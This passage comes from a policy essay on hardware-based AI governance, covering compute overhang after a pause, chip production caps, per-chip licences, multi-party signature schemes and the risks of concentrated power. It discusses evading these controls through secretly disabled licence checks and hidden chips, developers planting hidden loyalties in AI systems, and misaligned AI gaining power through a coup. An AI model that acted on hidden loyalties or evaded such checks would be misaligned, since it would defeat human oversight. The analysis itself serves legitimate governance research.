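A reader commenting on Forethought's post objects that more compute can't shorten every step. If researchers must wait a week for an experiment's result, they will still wait a week with 10,000 times as many chips. If such waits take up a tenth of the original year, the burst would last at least 36 days however fast the rest of the work became. It would last about 50 days in 2033 and 37 days in 2040. This is a strong objection to the figure of 14 hours, but even a burst of several weeks would leave little time for inspectors to notice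 it and for governments to agree on a response.

### Why more chips make an agreement less stable

A growing stock of chips also makes an agreement more likely to break down. According to Forethought, during the 2030s more and more companies and countries would have enough compute for a dangerous burst. Any of them might start one out of fear that another would start one first.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a similar problem for two rival countries. One is six months ahead, and both stop improving their AI. If the country behind secretly resumes on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. But compute keeps doubling every six months, so if it resumes after a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the faster inspectors have to detect cheating, which makes inspection more expensive.

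In Gan's example, after 18.9 months the monitoring costs the countries more than they gain from cooperating. If compute doubles every three months, that point comes after 10.9 months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, the agreement is worth keeping for 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so these dates aren't forecasts. The more reliable conclusion is that growth in compute shortens the time available to respond, even if neither country's AI has improved.

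### Limiting chip production

Governments could prevent most of the overhang by limiting chip production as well as training. They might ban new chip plants, cap yearly chip output, or freeze the total number of chips and let owners only replace those that wear out.

A cap on output would allow some growth at first. Manufacturers have sold roughly 30 million H100-equivalents in the past year. If they kept selling the same amount and each chip lasted five years, the world's stock would level off at:

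30 million × 5 years = 150 million H100-equivalents

That is about three times the 50 million sold so far. By the AI Futures Project's rule, it would make a burst roughly twice as fast, so a year-long burst would take five to six months instead. The cap would have to be on computing power, because a cap on the number of chips would let total computing power keep rising as designs improved.

The main downside is that everyone would have less compute than they expected. AI services would become more expensive, and alignment researchers could run fewer AI assistants. Developers would also find it harder to accept the "safety tax" of readable reasoning. Forethought considers this a serious drawback of its proposal to freeze hardware first.

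A country with its own chip plants would be best placed to cheat. If it secretly diverted 5% of the capped output, it would gain 1.5 million H100-equivalents a year, about as much computing power as Colossus 2. Watching the few leading plants is much easier than watching every data centre, but inspectors would have to tell AI chips from the phone processors that the same plants make. Governments could instead cap high-bandwidth memory, which phones don't use, though this would give China another reason to expand its own memory production.

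Forethought suggests two ways to keep leaked software from helping hidden projects: favouring methods that work only at large scale, and designing frontier software and chips for each other so that stolen software runs badly on other hardware. Both would limit small hidden projects, but a large state could copy the hardware too.

### Raising the limit gradually

If a pause ends by agreement, governments can release the stockpile in stages. Suppose developers have 100 times as much compute as when the pause began. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year. If the limit rose 4.5-fold a year, developers would need about three years to be able to use all of their compute, and progress from hardware would be no faster than before the pause.

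Owners lose much less this way than if their chips were destroyed, because they can use the rest of their hardware for inference in the meantime. But inspections would have to continue for the whole three years, and any large owner could cheat without buying more chips. Many would be tempted to. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* mentions the danger that a moratorium leaves many developers just below the threshold and ready to race when it ends.

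A gradual increase is a good way to end a pause that has succeeded, but it doesn't help if the agreement collapses, because by then nobody is enforcing the schedule.

### Disabling the chips if an agreement breaks down

Carrying out Plan A's threat to destroy a violator's data centres would also remove the stockpile, at least until the violator built more. But the injured country might hesitate to do this, because it would lose its own data centres in return.

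China would have a particular reason not to carry out the threat if the United States violated the deal. Plan A lets countries keep some chips in storage, safe from destruction, in proportion to what they had before the deal. If both countries lost all their other chips in 2040, China's compute would fall from more than half of the United States' total to a tenth of it.

Withholding the licences that Plan A's chips need does much less damage than bombing, but it may be too slow. A chip with eight days left on its licence could keep running for more than half of a 15-day burst, or all of a 14-hour one. Much shorter licences would fix this but make ordinary AI services less reliable. A violator might also have secretly disabled the licence check in advance.

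The threat may still discourage cheating, because a country can't be sure that its rival would hold back. But governments would rely on that uncertainty for years while the stockpile grew.

### Counting the safety research

A faster jump is less dangerous if researchers have already learned how to align the systems it produces. Gan's model of two countries includes this benefit while letting compute keep growing. The modeled chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% after a 12-month pause with safety research, 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36 months. In this model, the research lowers the risk far more than the overhang raises it.

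These figures assume that safety research is quite productive, based on the AI Futures Project's judgement of how much regulation could reduce the risk. They also assume that the pause holds until its planned end, and that the danger ends once the first country finishes developing top-expert AI. If the other country's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, a 24-month pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, compared with 99% if both race.

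The research requires no extra limit on chips, but as with Anthropic's 14-day wait, a developer could pass off capabilities work as safety research.

### Short and long pauses compared

The table compares three pauses. The one-year pause uses today's growth rate, and the ten-year pause with production running uses the growth rate from the Plan A scenario. In the third case, governments cap output at the past year's level. Each case assumes a burst that would take a year without a pause.

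| Pause | Growth in compute | Burst at 5-fold speed-up per tenfold compute | Burst at 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, production running | 2.5-fold | 6 months | 9 months |
| Ten years, production running | 10,000-fold | 14 hours | 23 days |
| Ten years, production capped | 3-fold | 5.6 months | 8.6 months |

The one-year pause creates a modest overhang and has little time to break down. One Plan A author puts the chance of a breakdown within ten years at 50%, which implies about 7% in the first year if the risk is the same every year. A one-year pause could still leave the world worse off if it came too late and researchers learned nothing from it, as in Gan's model, or if it used up the political will for a later, more useful one.

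The ten-year pause with production running could do the most harm. Whether it would be worse than no pause depends on how dangerous AI would have been anyway. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% without a pause, 2% if the pause holds, and 40% if it breaks down and a very fast burst follows. These numbers are invented, with an even chance of a breakdown:

Production running: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21%

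In that case, the pause doubles the risk. But for someone who starts from a risk of 80%, and expects 16% if the pause holds and 90% if it breaks down, even odds of each give an overall risk of 53%, so the same pause is well worth trying. Forethought makes this point about Plan A, arguing that a faster burst adds little danger if a catastrophe was almost certain, but a lot if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the burst.

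Capping production changes the result for the more optimistic person. If a breakdown only returns the risk to its original 10%:

Production capped: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%

But a cap on chips doesn't stop unused algorithms from accumulating. If efficiency improved threefold a year for ten years and nobody could use the new methods, a violator would gain a factor of about 59,000 in efficiency, far more than from the extra chips. A long pause with capped production could therefore still end in a sudden jump, unless governments also restricted research or let developers adopt better methods gradually.

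## Who holds the controls, and the risk of concentrated power

Capping chip production, releasing a stockpile in stages and restricting research would all give governments more power over computing, perhaps for decades. Premise 5 of the argument for hardware control is that this power doesn't create a danger comparable to the one it averts.

What counts as comparable depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as losing control of AI. Someone who expects a pause to halve a 10% risk of losing control should reject it if it adds more than five percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, but if they thought the pause would halve an 80% risk, they could accept up to 40 points. Nobody has good estimates of either risk, so people who fully agree on how governments might use the controls can still disagree about premise 5.

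*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide pause button that would include remote or automatic shutdown of large clusters, ceilings on training compute, a global chip register and identity checks on chip buyers. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that compute governance taken to extremes threatens privacy, exposes commercial secrets and centralises power.

### Governments and their citizens

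A government can use a chip register to see who owns large computers, and customer checks at cloud companies to see who rents them. If each chip also needs its own licence, officials can stop one owner's computers and leave everyone else's running. They could do this to a newspaper, an opposition party or a company that had fallen out of favour. If the reasons for safety decisions were secret, the victim might never learn that the shutdown was political.

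*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis in which Vipra warns that governments could monitor and shut down any computing they found inconvenient, including ordinary business in a state that favours certain companies. Vipra considers this likely because governments tend to find new uses for surveillance technology once they have it.

American export controls give this worry some support. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the controls began as a narrow restriction on China and within about two years had grown into a plan to regulate large chip clusters worldwide. The Trump administration later let Nvidia sell restricted chips in return for a share of the revenue, which has little to do with national security. But the government also cancelled the worldwide plan before enforcing it, so such powers can shrink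 again.

Governments can already do much of this by ordering a cloud company to hand over a customer's records or close the account, or by cutting off a data centre's electricity. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a few orders would reach it. Hardware control would also reach privately owned chips, and it would depend less on other people's cooperation. A cloud company's lawyers can challenge an order and its staff can leak it, but an official can decline to renew a chip's licence without help from either. The added danger is therefore probably greatest in countries where companies can now refuse an unlawful order, because authoritarian governments can already coerce people at home and have less to gain from a new way to do it.

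Ball's strongest objection is to chips that inspect the work they do. Such chips could block malicious uses of AI, so developers would not have to monitor their customers. But Ball thinks they would amount to a security hole required by law, and at worst a way for the government to watch all AI computing. American law already requires phone companies to give the police a way to tap calls, and Chinese hackers broke into the phone networks at least partly through that access. The objection is much weaker against a register or a count of operations, since neither gives an intruder access to the work itself.

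*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) makes a similar distinction between proving a fact and granting permission. When a chip only proves facts about its work, its owner knows what the government has asked for and can refuse. The government could punish the refusal, but the owner could challenge the demand in court. Licences for individual chips are much easier to abuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest a milder alternative called a region lock, which stops a chip unless it is close enough to an approved server. Officials could then shut down a whole region but couldn't target one owner in it.

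### Companies that shape the rules

Large AI companies could legally use hardware rules to keep out competitors. Suppose complying with the rules costs every chip owner $20 million a year. That is $20 per chip for a company with a million H100s, but $20,000 per chip, or two thirds of the purchase price, for a company with a thousand. A cap on chip production would also help companies that already have chips, because a newcomer might have to rent from its competitors.

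*The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that if a single vendor or country owns the technology behind the security features, everyone else will depend on that owner. It recommends open standards for attestation and verification, so that any manufacturer could build compatible chips while keeping the internal design of its security processors secret.

Ball explains that companies can capture a regulator without corruption, because they understand the technology better than the officials do and the officials come to rely on their judgement. Ball says technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules against competitors in recent decades, and worries at least as much about other lobbies. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could press a central AI regulator to hold back products that compete with them, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's work. If that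 regulator also set the limit on training, the same groups would have a reason to lobby for a low limit long after alignment researchers thought it safe to raise.

Companies can become dominant without controls on AI hardware. The five largest owners of compute have increased their share of the world's total while no law limited training, and the cost of chips already keeps nearly everyone from developing frontier models.

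A ceiling on training compute could help smaller developers. If the largest runs take 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a law limits everyone to 10^26, a company with a fifth of the leader's compute can train up to the limit in the time the leader's largest runs took before the law. A cap on chip supply would instead preserve the lead of whoever bought early. Governments that want both limits could require the largest chip owners to rent out part of their capacity on equal terms, though somebody would then have to decide who got it.

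### Ball's private alternative

Ball asks why people who distrust monopolies accept one in regulation. Under Ball's proposal, the government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, each with its own standards and methods for checking AI developers. Developers could choose to join one, and those that met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

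The private bodies would compete on cost and quality. Ball expects them to adopt new technology faster and raise money more easily than a government agency. His example of such an agency is the export-control bureau, which Congress has underfunded even though both parties support its work. A neutral private body might also persuade companies to share safety information that they would withhold from a regulator who could use it against them.

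Ball would have these bodies oversee whole companies rather than individual models, because any threshold for models soon goes out of date. Their oversight would cover research and internal use of AI as well as products, which suits alignment better than a law that applies only at release.

But Ball considers it senseless to limit compute within the United States, which is what people who want to delay frontier training propose. The private bodies are meant to make developers more careful while development continues. They couldn't stop a company that preferred to risk the lawsuits, and they would have no way to find hidden chips. Developers would also choose their own examiner, which gives examiners a reason to be lenient. Ball's safeguards against this rely on government oversight again. If alignment mostly needs better engineering practice, the scheme could achieve much of that with less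 concentrated power, but it wouldn't provide a delay if alignment needs a halt in development.

### A small group with AI that only it may run

Seizing power over a country normally takes the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how AI could remove the need for that cooperation. AI systems that obeyed only a head of state or a company's chief executive could replace the people who might refuse. A developer could also give AI systems a hidden loyalty that persisted after the army or the civil service adopted them. The danger grows if one group has AI far more capable than anyone else's, because no one else could match its plans or its cyberattacks.

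Hardware control could create that kind of exclusive access. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what might happen if the US government took over development of AI that matches people at every intellectual task. The government might be able to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct supplies to national defence, to claim so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether it could do so without approval from Congress or the courts. A working system of chip licences would make such a monopoly much easier to enforce.

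Exclusive access could also arise without hardware controls. If AI begins to improve itself quickly inside one company, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capability, and a few executives or their political allies would control the resulting AI.

A limit that applied to everyone would make this less likely, because others could catch up while the leader waited. But if the limit exempted one government's project, it would hold back everyone who might oppose that project. People who worry about coups should therefore pay more attention to the exemptions than to the limit.

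An exemption could also defeat the purpose of the delay. A group that used AI to seize power would have to trust its AI systems with weapons, policing and administration, and would have few people left to check them. If the systems were misaligned, the coup would give them an easy route to power.

For a centralised project, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over decisions such as training a new model or giving an AI system more permissions. Staff could raise objections anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve each one. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers and a plan for responding to an attempted power grab from inside the project. These measures should help against reckless managers but would be weaker against a president who could replace the board or classify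 the complaints.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also propose having outsiders examine AI systems for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the strongest capabilities. A legislature or court with AI as good as the executive's would have a better chance of noticing a plot. Institutions can still share access during a halt on training, as long as the halt leaves enough chips to run existing models for more than one of them.

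### Objections to Plan A as a bargain

Plan A's critics think it would concentrate power in the two governments that run it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* faults the plan for having no procedure to decide what to allow. In the scenario, the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until one gives way. The critique argues that countries sign agreements to narrow what they can settle by force. The World Trade Organization's dispute procedure, for example, is supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength.

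Either country could also use its power to destroy the other's data centres for purposes unrelated to AI. If China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, it might gain from destroying both countries' supplies. Chinese leaders might also worry about an unstable American president. Nuclear deterrence has the advantage that radar can detect missiles in the air, whereas the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a disputed judgement by a panel of experts.

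The critic's other main objection is about privacy. Plan A would move nearly all AI use into monitored data centres, where governments would have physical access to people's unencrypted requests. Companies would promise not to keep the requests of some customers, but the plan caps the hardware for this service:

| Privacy promise | Maximum hardware worldwide (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| No data kept | 100,000 |
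| Partial, probabilistic protection | 100 million |
| None | 100 billion |

At those maximums, about one chip in a million would come with the full promise and 99.9% would come with none. The plan would also ban new advanced open-weight models, so people couldn't avoid the monitoring by running such a model at home. The critic points out that nothing would hold the governments to even these limited promises, although the plan has elaborate mechanisms for enforcing the deal itself.

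A member of the AI Futures Project replied that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. The member called Anthropic's and OpenAI's current plans no better than the old proposals to concentrate power for the sake of safety. The member also said that Plan A could work without the ban on open weights and with much more private computing. This is an important concession, because it means the delay doesn't require the worst of the surveillance.

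Another reader doubted that such improvements would survive. The reader argued that for any plan that spreads power, there is a nearly identical plan that leaves power with the people carrying it out, and they will prefer that one. Only Plan S, which bans research that needs a lot of compute, might avoid the problem. Taken literally, the argument would rule out most government, since officials could always prefer laws that suited them better, yet constitutions do sometimes restrain them. But it is a good reason to prefer safeguards that officials can't remove quietly. For example, officials could easily drop a promise to delete data, but if the recording devices never received the data, they would have to replace the devices in every data centre to collect it.

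### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a safeguard of this kind in *d/acc* (2025). Industrial AI hardware would contain a security chip that let it keep running only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Any of the three could therefore stop the hardware by refusing to sign.

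The signatures would be the same for every device. Once the three bodies had published them, any owner could use them, so the bodies couldn't approve one company's chips and refuse another's. Buterin suggests that chips could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can secretly alter.

This would prevent the selective punishment that individual licences allow. Ordinary safety laws usually exempt militaries, but this would make it hard to do so. That matters to Buterin because he considers militaries the most likely source of a catastrophe from superintelligence. But a state with its own chip plants could still make unlocked chips for its army, so inspectors would have to monitor production too.

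Buterin wants the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He doesn't aim for 100% because he would exempt consumer hardware. He also expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage governments from extending the scheme to laptops. He would try legal liability first and sees the hardware scheme as a stopgap, because work that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

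The scheme would stop alignment researchers' AI systems along with everyone else's. In the earlier example of a well-timed one-year pause, 1,000 people and 20,000 AI researchers produced 2,700 useful years of research. If a 90% cut left only 2,000 of the AI researchers:

(1,000 + 2,000 × 0.1) × 0.9 = 1,080 useful years of research

A 99% cut would leave about 920, so Buterin's pause would give people time but take away most of the help that makes a late pause so valuable.

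Treating everyone alike also doesn't prevent blackmail. Any one of the three bodies could stop all the hardware by doing nothing, and could threaten to do so unless it got something it wanted. That would give each body a great deal of power, because at $30,000 per H100 and a five-year life, idling 50 million H100-equivalents would waste about $5.8 billion a week in hardware alone.

### Permission to run and agreement to stop

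Buterin's scheme makes blackmail easy because all three bodies have to agree to let the chips run, so any one of them can cause a shutdown by refusing. Requiring all three to agree to a shutdown instead would remove that power, but it would let any one of them block a shutdown.

Suppose each key holder makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, independently of the others. If all three must approve continued running, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is:

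1 − 0.9^3 = 0.271, or about 27%

The chips would keep running when they should stop only if all three wrongly approved, a chance of 0.1^3, or 0.1%. If all three had to agree to a stop instead, the chance of wrongly running and the chance of wrongly stopping would swap.

With five holders, three of whom must agree to a stop, a wrongful stop needs at least three mistakes:

10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 + 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 ≈ 0.0086, or about 0.9%

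Three mistakes are also needed to block a justified stop, so the chance of a wrongful refusal is 0.9% too.

An owner could block an order to stop, so engineers would have to apply the same voting rule through expiring licences. Chips would accept a licence signed by any three of the five holders, so three holders would have to withhold their signatures to stop them. Unlike stop orders, however, this system would also stop every chip if a war or cyberattack cut off three holders, once the licences expired, even though nobody had decided to stop them. Longer licences reduce that danger but delay a deliberate stop.

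Aarne and Petrie go further and suggest that a licence from any one of several major states should be enough to keep chips running. This would help prevent persecution, because no state could disable its opponents' chips on its own. But it would work poorly for enforcing a pause. If five states are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, at least one would wrongly keep the chips running in 41% of cases.

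These chances apply to a single decision, but Buterin's holders would decide every week. At 27% a week, the chance of at least one wrongful stop within four weeks would be 72%. To keep the yearly chance below 1%, each body could fail to sign only about once in 15,500 attempts. If any three of five signatures were enough, each holder could fail about once in 37 attempts. A weekly scheme that needs every signature is practical only if the bodies are extremely reliable or sign well in advance, and signing in advance makes the switch slower to use.

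### When key holders fail together

Key holders are unlikely to make their mistakes independently. They may rely on the same intelligence report, use the same software or depend on the same government for money. Suppose there is a 5% chance of something that makes them all fail at once, and that each otherwise fails just often enough to keep its total at 10%:

| Signatures needed to run | Wrongful stop, independent | Wrongful stop, with shared failures | Wrongful refusal, independent | Wrongful refusal, with shared failures |
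|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of three | 27% | 19% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 5.1% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Any one of five | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% | 28% |

The three-of-five rule is still the best compromise, but its errors are six times as common. Adding more holders would barely help, because the 5% comes from failures that affect all of them. Choosing holders that depend on different governments, experts and computer systems would help more. That is a reason not to choose only Western allies, and not to let all the holders take advice from the same AI model.

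Dividing the keys also gives no protection if the chip's designer has built in a hidden way around them. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that America's National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. They suggest giving each chip two security processors, one made by each of two rival blocs, and having the chip lock if their outputs differ. This might raise the cost of the security features from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. It would stop one bloc from secretly unlocking chips, but it might let either bloc shut them down by using a hidden flaw in one processor to make the outputs differ.

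A state might also secretly break the protections on its own chips. If changing the rules required its signature, it could veto any repair and become the only country not bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie think fear of this could make rules enforced by the chip unacceptable to major states. They favour agreements based on verification, because a country that discovers cheating can respond at once without first breaking the protections on its own chips.

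### Privacy, courts and expiry dates

Some checks reveal very little about the work. Ansari describes a scheme in which cloud companies count the chip-hours each customer uses, without looking at data or code, and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a training run would take about 56 million H100-hours to reach it at half the chips' peak speed. A warning at a tenth of the threshold would come after 5.6 million, far more than any ordinary customer would use. A customer could divide the work between several companies, and the companies would have to compare accounts to catch this, which would reveal more.

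Checks like this keep people's computations private but not their identities. A list of everyone who rents 10,000 chips is fairly harmless because most of them are large companies, but a list of everyone who rents 16 would include small research groups and perhaps political organisations. A government could misuse that list without seeing their data.

Courts can protect owners only if they act quickly. If officials withhold an eight-day licence and a judge takes a month to hear the case, the chips may sit idle for more than three weeks before anyone examines the reasons. A better rule would require a judge's approval before officials stop a particular owner's chips. In an emergency, officials could act first, but the stop would end after a few days unless a judge extended it. This rule would do little in a country without independent courts, and it is unclear which court could overrule an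 international group of key holders.

An expiry date on the law behind chip licences can also protect people. Owners should get their freedom back when that law expires, but a chip that still needs a licence would stop for good once its last one ran out. Legislators who want the power to be temporary would have to require a way to unlock the chips permanently, and make sure officials couldn't withhold it when the law lapsed. A legislature could still keep renewing an emergency law. Sastry and colleagues recommend regular reviews of which technologies need control, and reviews would help most if a power ended unless somebody made a fresh case for it.

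### Narrow scope and guaranteed access

Sastry and colleagues, Buterin, and Aarne and Petrie all want to limit controls to specialised AI chips and leave ordinary people's devices alone. This is probably the most valuable safeguard as long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips, because few people own that many.

Better algorithms would make it harder to keep. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today. After five years of threefold yearly progress, the same model would take:

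10,000 ÷ 3^5 ≈ 41 chips

At sixfold progress it would take one or two. A short pause can therefore leave small users alone, but a long one would have to restrict them too or leave dangerous training uncontrolled. This is why most of the argument that hardware control threatens liberty applies to long pauses, unless governments also slow research on algorithms, which restricts people in a different way.

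Guaranteed access to compute would limit what officials or companies could do by withholding it. Besides the permanent right to use chips in small groups, Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always run certain approved work, such as models that evaluators have found safe. A newspaper or hospital could then keep using its existing AI even if it lost the government's favour.

A public share of large-scale compute would help people who can't afford their own. One per cent of the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents sold so far would be 500,000, enough to give 10,000 research groups 50 each. Every group could run its own copy of a large model, and outside researchers could check companies' safety claims without asking the companies for help. But the body allocating the chips could favour its friends, so fixed shares or a lottery among qualified applicants would be safer than case-by-case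 decisions.

### Which hardware powers are worth their risk

A power is less dangerous if it affects everyone alike, doesn't reveal what people are computing and needs many people to carry it out. It is more useful for alignment if it stops frontier training but leaves existing models running. By those standards the main options compare roughly as follows:

| Hardware power | Delay it could give | Risk of abuse |
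|---|---|---|
| Register of large clusters | None alone, but other limits depend on it | Low, if small owners are exempt |
| Inspection of declared training at large sites | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Large, while training needs heavy communication | Low |
| Shared licences for all chips, with three of five signatures | Large, but also stops alignment researchers' AI | Moderate |
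| Throttling of particular chips | Hours or days | Moderate to high |
| Separate licence for each chip or owner | Large | High |
| Reading all prompts and outputs | Little for a halt on training | Very high |

The slow links that Scher and Thiergart suggest are the best option, because they hinder large training runs without exposing anyone's work or stopping existing models. An official who wanted to silence an opponent would gain little from them, because tightening one owner's links would require a site visit and leave evidence. However, large clusters would have to be registered.

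Ma and Forzani favour throttling partly because a chip could run at full speed until a problem arose, whereas export controls restrict a chip permanently. Throttling also looks gentler than a shutdown, but it may be harder to detect. A political opponent whose AI slowed somewhat might not notice, or might be unable to prove that anyone had caused it. If governments use throttles, they should have to tell the chip's owner and record each use.

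Shared licences make sense as a reserve for an emergency in which even existing models are dangerous. They should need signatures from key holders in rival blocs and treat every chip alike, including those of the governments that hold the keys. Licences for individual owners could give about as much delay and would be more convenient, since officials could spare hospitals and alignment researchers. But they would also let officials deny licences to particular owners. A government that wants to exempt safety research could instead publicly name a few monitored sites in advance and leave the lock off their chips.
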